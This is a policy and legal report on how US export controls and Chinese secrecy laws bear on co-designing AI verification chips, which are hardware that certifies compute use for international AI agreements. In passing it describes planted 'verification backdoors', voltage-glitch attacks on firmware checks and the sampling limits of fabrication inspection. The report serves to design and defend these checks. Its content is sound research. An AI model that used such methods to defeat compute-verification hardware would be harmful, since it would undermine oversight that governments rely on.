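# Export-control and secrecy law as barriers to co-developing AI verification chips with China

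## What would American and Chinese engineers have to share to build a verification chip together?

An AI verification chip is hardware, inside or beside an AI chip, that produces trustworthy evidence of how the AI chip's owner uses it. Researchers have proposed such hardware mainly for agreements between states. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train or run large AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its models, data or code. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

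Some researchers argue that rivals would trust verification chips only if they designed them together. Co-development here means that engineers from both countries design, review or test the same hardware, rather than exchange finished products. Both countries legally restrict what their engineers may hand over or explain to foreigners, a problem the technical literature mostly leaves aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), for example, sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, but explicitly assesses only technical feasibility and excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. How much the law would hinder co-development depends on what the chip does and what the engineers would have to share.

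### How the chip produces evidence

One of the most detailed public designs goes by the name of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe two main parts. A guarantee processor, which is a small secure processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors what goes in and out, and signs or enforces claims about it. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets inside, including the private key with which the processor signs. (Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can make one.)

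*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches how the guarantee processors could count arithmetic operations across many AI chips, so that a developer could prove a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip and attaches it to any data it sends. When it receives a list, it keeps the higher figure for each chip, which prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The lists give the correct total of 3,000, whereas with a single running total chip A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a million chips the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips already exchange. Data from outside the cluster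 gets a digital fingerprint and its own entry, since the developer could otherwise slip in the results of an earlier, undeclared run.

When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate of the number of training operations. In the version that Petrie and colleagues envisage, the rival government sees only a claim that training took fewer than some number of operations, without learning the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

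A government that relies on this certificate has to believe that the counting logic is correct, that nobody has opened the enclosure, that the factory built what the designers drew, and that the signing key exists nowhere else. Much of the hardware behind those beliefs is still missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, list what engineers have yet to produce:

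- openly published and heavily vetted chip designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing
- a way to check a scanned chip against the code that describes its design
- network taps, which copy the data passing between AI chips (or proof that some existing product will do)
- sensors for quantities such as power use
- tamper-proof server enclosures.

They expect that, until that work makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around the hardware-based methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also judged that most verification approaches needed years of research, though they thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. By mid-2026 the public work had reached the pilot stage. The hardware firm Amodo reports in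 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and that the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on which a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes its findings.

### Why one side's chip may not satisfy the other

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give several reasons to doubt that it would work for one country to finish a chip and offer it to the other. Commercial security features often depend on the manufacturer's other proprietary systems, so other makers cannot easily copy them. Their designers usually worked to a product deadline and planned for attackers weaker than a hostile state. Open-source designs avoid many of these problems, but a designer can still plant a weakness too subtle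 for a later reader to notice. Aarne and Petrie cite two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses.

They set out three routes to a design that both sides could accept, and expect a real project to mix them.

The easiest option is to establish trust in an existing design. The parties would put a design like OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, through an international review in which the designers justify every choice. Aarne and Petrie think such a review could probably settle worries about hidden flaws, so they do not claim that joint design from scratch is strictly necessary. But the review is itself co-development, because the reviewers need the design files and answers to their questions.

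A new joint design would suit states that no review of an existing design could reassure. The engineers would debate each decision as they made it, which would make it easier to notice a choice that nobody could justify on technical grounds. The case for joint design is strongest for the enclosure, because mathematicians can prove a good deal about a processor's logic after it is written, while physical defences are less well understood and offer no comparable proof.

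With redundant components, each bloc supplies its own version of the same part. For example, each could build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs disagreed. This could reduce what the engineers have to share, but both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosure that guards the other's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the processors and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

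### Is this a sensible thing for rivals to cooperate on?

A government might accept all this and still decide that the risks of cooperating outweigh the value of the chip. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined such risks for verification mechanisms, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluations in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm. They judged verification and protocols to be less challenging areas than the other two, mainly because verification mostly confirms claims that have already been made. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used does little to help anyone train a better model.

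They give two warnings that apply directly to chips. Developing hardware mechanisms could require deep knowledge of existing hardware, which a state may consider too sensitive to share with a rival. A partner could also insert what they call "verification backdoors", flaws that would later let it feign compliance. They suggest addressing the first risk with mechanisms that do not depend on the details of the AI chip, and the second with open-source development and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

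Their favourable verdict covers a broad field, including mathematical proofs about software, audits of training data and watermarks on AI-generated media, and a joint chip is probably one of the harder cases. In one of their historical examples, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do so partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Engineers might be able to explain a small, published guarantee processor without revealing sensitive information, but this seems harder for the inside of a leading AI chip.

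A web search found no joint US-Chinese project to build verification hardware, and Amodo names none in its survey of current work, though an unpublicized one could exist. The two countries do hold talks and conduct joint research. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University, where the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. It argues that cooperation has survived in research, while the governments don't coordinate on regulation or standards. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

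### Seven packages of work

Petrie and Aarne divide the research for a first working system into four projects followed by integration, at a cost of 10 to 100 million dollars. Their estimates for the four projects total very roughly 50 to 90 person-years. Export law applies to particular items and transfers, so it helps to divide the work instead by what is transferred, which gives seven packages.

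1. Written specification. The engineers exchange documents: which claims the chip must be able to prove, which attacks it must survive, how it connects to other equipment, and whose signatures an update needs. A large part of this is a common language for describing AI workloads, for which Petrie and Aarne allow about 20 person-years together with the checking system. Most of it reads like a technical standard. The list of attacks is more delicate, since a government that insists on a defence against some unusual technique hints at what it knows how to do.

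2. Secure-processor logic design. What passes is source code, both the code that describes the circuits and the firmware that runs on them, along with test results and the reasoning behind each choice. The processor needs a secure start-up sequence, a good random number generator, protection against deliberate voltage glitches, and encryption circuits that ideally keep up with 800 gigabits per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for the processor design.

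3. Tamper-resistant enclosure. Here the engineers share drawings, materials, sensor layouts, physical samples and a good deal of craft knowledge. One option is a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. Another adds capacitors that destroy the AI chip on intrusion, although for verification alone it is enough that tampering leaves a visible trace. Adapting existing methods of that simpler kind might take 2 to 10 person-years. Makers of the best enclosures publish very little about them, because secrecy is part of the protection. So the component that most needs joint design, on Aarne and Petrie's account, is also one whose specialists are least used to explaining it.

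4. Integration into an AI chip. The AI chip's maker has to reveal things about its product, such as how outside devices read its memory, when its calculations start and finish, and how it handles heat (up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200). If the guarantee processor goes onto the AI chip itself, the maker has to be closely involved. Petrie and Aarne prefer to begin with the network card, through which data passes on its way to other servers. A guarantee processor placed there can treat the AI chip largely as a black box, and the maker gives away less. The price is some security, because an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the chip it monitors.

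5. Fabrication. Layout files and test programs go to the factory, and knowledge of the production line goes to whoever watches it. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and detailed imaging of randomly chosen chips. If inspectors sample a fraction p of the output and an attacker has slipped in n bad chips, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one chip in a thousand sampled and a thousand bad chips, that is about 63 per cent. With ten bad chips it is only 1 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out. Sampling therefore cannot replace access to the line.

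6. Attack testing. Both sides receive finished devices and try to break them, then exchange their tools, methods and results. One common attack disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when it checks whether its firmware is genuine, so that the check passes when it should fail. The results are double-edged. A report of an unrepaired flaw tells the designers what to fix and tells a cheat how to cheat, and the same technique may well work on other secure chips.

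7. Key provisioning. Someone has to put a unique private key into each device, or have the device generate one, and record the matching public key. The engineers exchange public keys, device numbers and procedures, and each side needs to see enough of the process to be sure that nobody has kept a copy of a private key, because with a copy one could sign false certificates at will. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare them.

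### The laws these exchanges meet

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it can include engineering advice as well as design files. Aarne and Petrie's remedy for hidden backdoors requires engineers to explain their choices to one another in detail. If the EAR control the technology involved, those explanations may need a licence just as drawings do. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States.

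The State Department has its own rules for military items and services, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Classification is a separate system, in which the US government declares information secret and restricts it to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work.

Several Chinese laws also affect these exchanges. The Export Control Law lets the government require licences for exporting dual-use and military items and related technology. The Cryptography Law reserves two classes, core and common cryptography, for protecting state secrets, and treats cryptography for other information as commercial. The Law on Guarding State Secrets forbids passing a state secret to a foreigner without official approval. The Data Security Law provides for controls on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest.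 Transferring such data abroad requires a security assessment. If an American engineer sends an enclosure drawing to Beijing, American rules apply to the drawing and Chinese rules to the comments a Chinese reviewer sends back.

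## Which parts of a verification chip does US export law control?

That enclosure drawing may need an export licence, depending on how US law classifies it. A small processor that only counts operations and signs the result probably doesn't need a licence for an ordinary Chinese recipient, and neither do most of its design files. A leading AI chip does need one, and so do files showing how such a chip reaches its speed. For items between these two cases, the licence requirement often depends on whether the security hardware encrypts anything.

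Exporters classify each item separately, so a chip, its firmware and its drawings can end up under different rules.

### From jurisdiction to licence

An exporter has to rule out the ITAR, under which the State Department licenses items on the US Munitions List, before turning to the EAR. The EAR cover nearly everything else. The law firm Covington explained their scope to makers of chip-design software in SEMI's *ESD Alliance 2026 Export Webinar* (2026). The EAR apply to every item inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items. For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made item comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. It can also come under them because of the American tools used to make it. The 25 per cent threshold does not apply to encryption technology, so if a Swiss laboratory builds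 even a little controlled American encryption technology into its own, the EAR apply to the result.

The exporter then looks for the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. The first digit gives the field: 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security. The letter gives the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. So 3A090 covers certain advanced chips, and 3E001 covers the technology for developing or producing those chips and other listed electronics. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99.

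Each ECCN has one or more reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. National security and regional stability controls usually require a licence for exports to China, while the general anti-terrorism controls do not. Even an EAR99 item can need a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List or is a military end user, or if the exporter knows the item will be used for certain purposes.

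### Two chips and their scores

For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers usually count each one as two operations, so datasheet speeds normally include the factor of 2 already. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros don't count, though manufacturers often advertise them.

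Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. A guarantee processor that performs one trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8 (1 × 8). It would score 16 if each operation were a full multiply-accumulate, but its classification would be the same.

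BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip area, in square millimetres, that the factory makes with modern non-planar transistors. The thresholds are:

- 3A090.a: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92
- 3A090.b: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

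These figures come from the February 2025 text. BIS has since issued a large new rule, in force from 19 November 2026, but the detailed summary in the National Law Review (2026) mentions no change to these figures.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for export to China on regional-stability grounds. Since a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS has reviewed applications for certain chips case by case. The guarantee processor's TPP is one two-hundredth of 1,600, the lowest TPP in any of the thresholds. No density test applies below 1,600, so it doesn't matter that the processor would have a density of 2 on four square millimetres of silicon, which is above the 1.6 threshold. The processor would probably fall under 3A991, a residual entry for less sensitive electronics that BIS controls mainly on anti-terrorism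 grounds.

That result holds only while the processor is a separate item. Because BIS adds up all the processing units on a chip, a security block on the AI chip is part of a 3A090.a chip. A separate processor sealed into an enclosure with an H100 is also controlled, because 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips. Starting with the network card, as Petrie and Aarne prefer, keeps the security hardware out of 3A090, as long as the card is exported without the AI chip.

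A prototype of a guarantee processor might need a licence for export to China even if the final chip did not. Engineers often test a design on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. ECCN 3A001 controls FPGAs for national-security reasons if their serial links can carry 500 gigabits a second or more in one direction, and a guarantee processor should ideally keep up with 800 gigabits a second.

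BIS can also require a licence for a chip that falls below the thresholds. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP just under 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told the company that the chip needed a licence, citing its memory and interconnect bandwidth. A guarantee processor with a score of 8 is less likely to be treated this way, but BIS could still require a licence for it.

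### Are the security block's design files AI-chip technology?

If the engineers do want to put the security block on the AI chip, they would want to show Chinese reviewers the block's design files without showing them the rest of the chip. Technology for developing a 3A090.a chip falls under 3E001 and needs a licence for China, so sharing the block's files would need a licence if they count as such technology.

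The EAR's General Technology Note limits 3E001 to technology that is "required" for the controlled item. The EAR define "required" technology as the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. In their example, BIS controls a product if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, but can reach 400 by adding D and E. D and E are therefore "required" and the other three are not, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

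Under that test, there is a good argument that the security block is not controlled. The controlled performance of a 3A090.a chip is its TPP and density, and the chip would reach both without the block. Adding the guarantee processor to an H100 would raise the TPP from about 15,800 to about 15,808. It would lower the density from about 19.4 to 19.3, because the block would add four square millimetres to a chip of 814 and does almost no arithmetic. Code that checks firmware or signs a counter is in the same position as technique A.

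The case against has two parts. First, a block's files rarely describe only the block. Reviewers may also need integration details, such as how the AI chip reads its memory, and some of those details are a large part of why the chip is fast. Second, technology can be "required" for a controlled product and also useful for an uncontrolled one, and BIS then controls it for both. If the designers invented a faster on-chip connection so that monitoring would not slow the AI chip down, calling it a security feature would not exempt it from 3E001.

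Export controls can apply because of how a chip is made, even if the chip is slow. ECCN 3E905 covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure that chipmakers use in their newest processes. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the June 2026 text of the EAR section that sets many of these licence requirements, applies the 3E905 requirement worldwide. The code that describes a block's logic does not depend on the type of transistor, but the physical layout and production recipes do, so sharing those could fall under 3E905.

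So BIS would probably accept that the logic of a self-contained signing block is outside 3E001, but reject the same claim for many of the integration files. The developers can ask BIS for a formal classification by submitting a technical description of the item and a proposed ECCN with reasons. They would do best to ask separately about the block's logic code, interface documents and physical layout, because a single request for "the security block" could lead BIS to classify everything at the level of the most sensitive file. The classification would cover only the design described, so a substantial change would need a new request. It also would not settle whether the ITAR apply, which the State Department decides.

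Even with a favourable answer, the purpose of the transfer can still trigger a licence requirement. According to SEMI's slides, section 744.23 of the EAR imposes separate licence requirements where an exporter knows that software or other items will help to develop or produce advanced computing items. This control may not apply if American engineers send the block's code to a Chinese reviewer who only looks for flaws, but it probably does if they send it to a Chinese company to build into its own AI chip, whatever the code's ECCN. This complicates co-development, because an agreement between the two countries would need the hardware in Chinese AI chips as well as American ones.

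### Signing and encrypting

The encryption controls are in category 5. ECCN 5A002 covers equipment and chips, 5D002 the corresponding software, and 5E002 the technology. They apply to "cryptography for data confidentiality", the EAR's term for, roughly, keeping information secret. The definition excludes authentication, digital signatures, data-integrity checks and the management of keys for those functions. For symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, the controls apply to keys longer than 56 bits, a length that practically all modern encryption exceeds.

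A chip that counts an AI chip's operations, computes a digital fingerprint of the count and signs it with a 256-bit key is outside 5A002, because signing is an excluded function regardless of key length. The chip is instead classified under 3A991 or another entry, depending on its other features. A secure start-up sequence that only checks the firmware's signature is also outside 5A002.

If the chip also encrypts its logs so that only the inspectors can read them, using AES, a standard encryption method, with a 256-bit key, then 5A002 applies because the chip keeps data confidential with a key longer than 56 bits. Its firmware may fall under 5D002, and the design files for the encryption circuits under 5E002. All of these need a licence for China unless an exception applies. BIS has a broad exception for commercial encryption, with conditions. Encryption products on general sale to the public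 get a lighter classification, but a chip built for an agreement between two governments would be unlikely to qualify.

The controls still apply to a chip with its encryption switched off if the user can turn it on by any means other than a secure activation mechanism that meets the EAR's definition. This matters for anyone who starts from an existing security chip. OpenTitan, the open-source design that Aarne and Petrie suggest reviewing internationally, includes a circuit for AES encryption. Its publication may take the design files out of the EAR, but it does not exempt physical chips.

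A team that wanted to avoid 5A002 would therefore have to build a chip without usable encryption and protect the logs another way, for example by having the data centre's ordinary equipment encrypt them later. This would mean giving up some functions, since the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe includes fast encryption circuits for traffic between servers. The chip could still sign the certificate of training operations, which is what a rival government most needs.

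AI chips often contain encryption circuits, but classifying them as encryption products under category 5 does not avoid the advanced-chip licence requirements. BIS has added paragraphs ending in ".z", such as 5A002.z, which apply those requirements to encryption products that reach the 3A090 thresholds.

Neighbouring entries affect the enclosure and the attack testing. ECCN 5A003 covers equipment specially designed to reduce stray signals that could leak information, beyond what safety and interference standards require. An enclosure with heavy shielding against electronic eavesdropping may be covered, but a plain mesh that detects drilling probably is not. ECCN 5A004 covers equipment designed to defeat cryptography or extract keys. That could include a rig that testers build to extract the signing key from a guarantee processor, but not an ordinary laboratory power supply. The EAR also control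 technology for developing "intrusion software", but exempt reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. Test reports to the joint design team would often fit this exemption, but it applies only to the intrusion-software control, not to 5A004 or 5E002.

### When the chip becomes a military item

The ITAR cover cryptography in Category XIII of the US Munitions List. The entry includes military or intelligence equipment for breaking codes, and military or intelligence cryptographic systems that can keep information secret, along with their key-management systems, chips and software. Information directly related to such items is controlled as "technical data", and helping a foreigner to design one is a "defense service". An engineer could therefore need State Department approval to give advice, even without sharing any drawings.

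Strong encryption alone does not make a chip military. A guarantee processor that a civilian company builds from commercial parts and published algorithms should stay under the EAR. Military controls are more likely to apply if the team borrows from defence work. For instance, if a manufacturer offers tamper protection that it developed for a missile, drawings of that protection are likely to be technical data about the missile, even if the team intends to put the protection around an AI chip.

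The word "intelligence" could also cause difficulty, since intelligence agencies would probably help interpret the evidence from verification chips. Their use of the evidence should not make a commercial chip an intelligence item, but that argument would be much weaker if an agency had commissioned the chip for its own monitoring or contributed a secret design. In doubtful cases, the developers can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination of whether the ITAR or the EAR apply.

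ITAR control matters more for China than for most countries because section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a policy of denying China licences for defence articles and services. Congress separately suspended munitions licences for China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but allowed the president to lift the suspension in the national interest. The ITAR have no equivalent of the 25 per cent allowance, so one controlled component can bring a whole device under the embargo. A joint team would have to exclude ITAR material from the start, because removing it later would not undo an earlier disclosure.

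Moving a military part to the Commerce Department's list does not solve this. The EAR's "600 series" entries cover less sensitive military items, including electronics under 3A611. According to the eCFR, BIS reviews applications to export these items to China in line with the ITAR embargo.

### Chips made outside the United States

Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, and a joint project might prefer a factory outside both the US and China. American law can still apply through the foreign direct product rules. *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, explains that these rules cover certain foreign-made products with no American content. They apply if the product is made directly with American technology or software, or if the factory or its essential equipment is itself a product of American technology or software. Advanced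 factories generally depend on American equipment, so they will usually meet the second condition.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies to listed products, including 3A090 chips and computers containing them. It therefore covers an H100-class chip from Taiwan, but not a guarantee processor with a score of 8. The rule applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so inside a foreign-made board or server. Other foreign direct product rules depend on the customer and apply when particular Entity List companies are involved.

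US law can apply to a Chinese company's own designs. The June 2026 text of the EAR requires a licence to send certain production technology for 3A090 chips out of China if a Chinese company developed it with software subject to the EAR. The requirement excludes many destinations, mostly US allies and partners. But a Chinese AI-chip maker might need permission from both the US and Chinese governments to send its production files to a joint laboratory in Malaysia.

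### What changed in November 2026

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from using data centres in third countries to rent computing power they are not allowed to buy. The rule's provisions on factories matter more for a verification chip. They build on an earlier presumption, under which a factory or packaging company that exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise in one of the permitted ways.

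The presumption depends on the chip's manufacturing process rather than its speed, so it can apply to a tiny guarantee processor. Under the 2025 text, a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer could overcome the presumption. The factory or a BIS-approved packaging company could also overcome it by certifying that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that a guarantee processor would easily meet. According to the National Law Review, the new rule no longer allows transistor-count certification if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The designer generally has to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a factory or packaging company transfers an advanced 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

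A Chinese company cannot become an authorised designer. The status is open only to companies from Taiwan and two groups of countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that these exclude even Israel. A Chinese designer would have to persuade BIS to approve it individually. So if a Chinese company designed the guarantee processor and ordered it from a Taiwanese factory on a 7-nanometre process, the factory would have to presume that a chip with a score of 8 was a data-centre AI chip. If the designer were an approved American company, a datasheet showing the score would be enough to overcome that presumption.

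The rule is less clear when the designers come from both countries. It considers the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately, so a joint company in Singapore with a Chinese parent would face the stricter treatment. A joint team could ask BIS how it would treat an American company of record with Chinese co-designers, or it could use an older planar process, such as 28 nanometres, which the presumption does not cover. The older process would probably suit a simple signing chip better than one that has to encrypt 800 gigabits a second.

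The end-use controls can also apply if the chip is made in China. SEMI's slides describe a licence requirement for American chip-design software or technology when the exporter knows it will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. Another requirement covers category 3 software for chip production at a Chinese factory when the exporter does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips.

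The November rule also affects test laboratories outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips has applied since 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS now says the requirement also covers exports on such a company's behalf, for example when the company is the buyer. An H100 for a Chinese-owned laboratory in Geneva therefore needs a licence, just as one for Beijing does.

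Remote testing may be easier. The new data-centre control applies above 12 million TPP of access for Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A test cluster of 32 such chips would total roughly 506,000 TPP, or 4 per cent of the threshold. However, Holland & Knight report that BIS also reads the older requirement to cover chips for a data centre if a Chinese company is its main remote user, with more than half of its computing capacity. A small foreign testbed could therefore need a licence if it were mostly for Chinese companies, but might not if they used it for a minority of the time.

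BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so these details may change.

### The seven packages

The table gives the likely classification of each package for transfers from the United States to an ordinary civilian recipient in China, assuming the material is unpublished and none of it comes from military work. Additional or different rules apply to partners on the Entity List and to releases to Chinese engineers inside the United States.

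| Package | Likely ECCN | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | EAR99 or 3E991 (technology for less sensitive electronics); 5E002 if it explains how to build the encryption | Usually none for requirements and interfaces; needed for encryption know-how unless an exception applies |
| Secure-processor logic design | Signing only: 3E991 for circuit designs, EAR99 or 3D991 for firmware. With encryption: 5E002 and 5D002 | Usually none for signing only, unless the design is going into a Chinese AI chip; otherwise a licence or exception |
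| Tamper-resistant enclosure | EAR99 for a simple mesh; 5A003 and 5E002 for special shielding against leaking signals | Usually none for the simple version; probably needed for the shielded one |
| Integration into an AI chip | 3E001 for files that help explain the chip's performance; 3A090.a or 4A090 for sample hardware; possibly 3E905 | Needed for most useful detail about a leading AI chip |
| Fabrication | 3E991 for a simple signing chip; 3E001 or 3E905 for advanced production technology | Depends on the factory, process and designer; likely for advanced processes |
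| Attack testing | The device keeps its own ECCN; 5A004, 5D002 or 5E002 for key-extraction tools and methods | Often none for signing-only samples and simple flaw reports; likely for specialised tools |
| Key provisioning | None or EAR99 for public keys and device numbers; 5A002 or 5D002 for equipment or software that encrypts private keys for storage or transfer | None for public keys; a licence or exception for the encryption equipment. A key that unlocks an AI chip may need the same licence as the chip |

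## When does working with a Chinese engineer or institution need a US licence?

Those classifications are based on an ordinary civilian recipient in China. The need for a licence also depends on who takes part in the work, where they are, who they work for and what they will do with the chip. An American company can usually send the design files of a signing-only guarantee processor to a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List. The company needs a licence to send the same files to Huawei, and BIS would probably refuse it.

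### When a conversation counts as an export

Under the EAR, revealing technology or source code to a foreign person is a "release", which can happen through visual or other inspection or through an oral or written exchange. A reviewer can therefore receive controlled technology by seeing a drawing on a screen, hearing an answer over lunch or walking along a production line.

An inspection or conversation releases technology only if it reveals the technology itself. A visitor who sees a sealed guarantee processor on a bench learns roughly how big it is, but not how to design one. If the visitor looks at the enclosure's conductive mesh under a microscope while an engineer explains the spacing of the lines, that probably releases some of the technology for making the mesh. The two sides can freely discuss timetables, budgets and the division of labour, because these are not technology in the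 EAR's sense, but the reasons behind each design choice often are.

Similarly, BIS has said that being able to access controlled technology is not in itself a release. If a Chinese engineer has an account on a server that holds encryption design files but never opens them, no release has taken place. However, a company that gives someone a password or decryption key, knowing that this will lead to a release, needs the same permission as for the release itself. The company would also want logs showing who opened which files.

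If a Chinese tester logs in to a prototype in California and attacks it remotely, the owner has not exported the prototype, because it has not left the country. Any source code or design details that appear on the tester's screen still count as a release. Congress may tighten the rules on remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS control remote access to advanced computing infrastructure in cases of serious security risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

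### Whose nationality counts

US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons under the EAR's rules on releases. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore work on the same EAR-controlled files as an American colleague.

For everyone else, BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The ITAR are stricter. They count every citizenship a person holds or has held, so the same engineer would still count as Chinese for military technology. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes.

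A "deemed reexport" is the equivalent outside the United States. If a Swiss laboratory lawfully receives American encryption technology and shows it to a Chinese citizen on its staff, that is a deemed reexport to China, even though the technology has not left Switzerland. The laboratory needs permission unless one of the EAR's exemptions for certain employees applies.

When American employers petition for an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, they must certify whether they need an export licence to release technology to the worker.

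### One design review in three places

Suppose an American company wants comments on three files. The first contains the logic of a signing-only guarantee processor, the second describes its encryption circuits, and the third explains how the processor reads a leading AI chip's memory without slowing the chip down.

A Chinese citizen on the company's own staff in California can usually see the signing logic without a licence. An exception for employees covers the encryption file, if the company meets the exception's terms. Sharing at least part of the memory file probably requires a licence, because the file may reveal how the AI chip's processor cores work.

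If a reviewer visiting from Beijing works for a Chinese institute and will report back to it, the company should treat what it shows her as an export to China, because it knows the technology will leave with her. Exemptions for deemed exports would then not cover the disclosure. Joint reviews will normally work this way, because they are meant to let the Chinese side reach its own conclusions.

If the review takes place in Beijing, the company is exporting to China. The signing logic usually still needs no licence for a civilian partner, but the other two files do unless an exception applies. The nationality of each attendee also matters. If a Pakistani researcher on the Chinese team attends, the release to him is a deemed reexport to Pakistan and may need separate permission.

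Sharing a screen on a video call can count as an export to more than one country. Showing it to a viewer in Beijing is an export to China, and showing it to a Chinese citizen in California on a work visa is a deemed export. For a Chinese citizen in Geneva, the company has to consider the rules for both Switzerland and China. The company needs permission for every viewer or has to split the meeting. The EAR exempt some unclassified files that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, but not files that someone deliberately stores in China. Even when a file is exempt, showing its contents to a viewer is still a release.

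Even technology that came from China is subject to the EAR once it is in the United States. If a reviewer in Beijing suggests a better encryption circuit and the Americans add it to their files, they may need a licence to send the revised files back to her.

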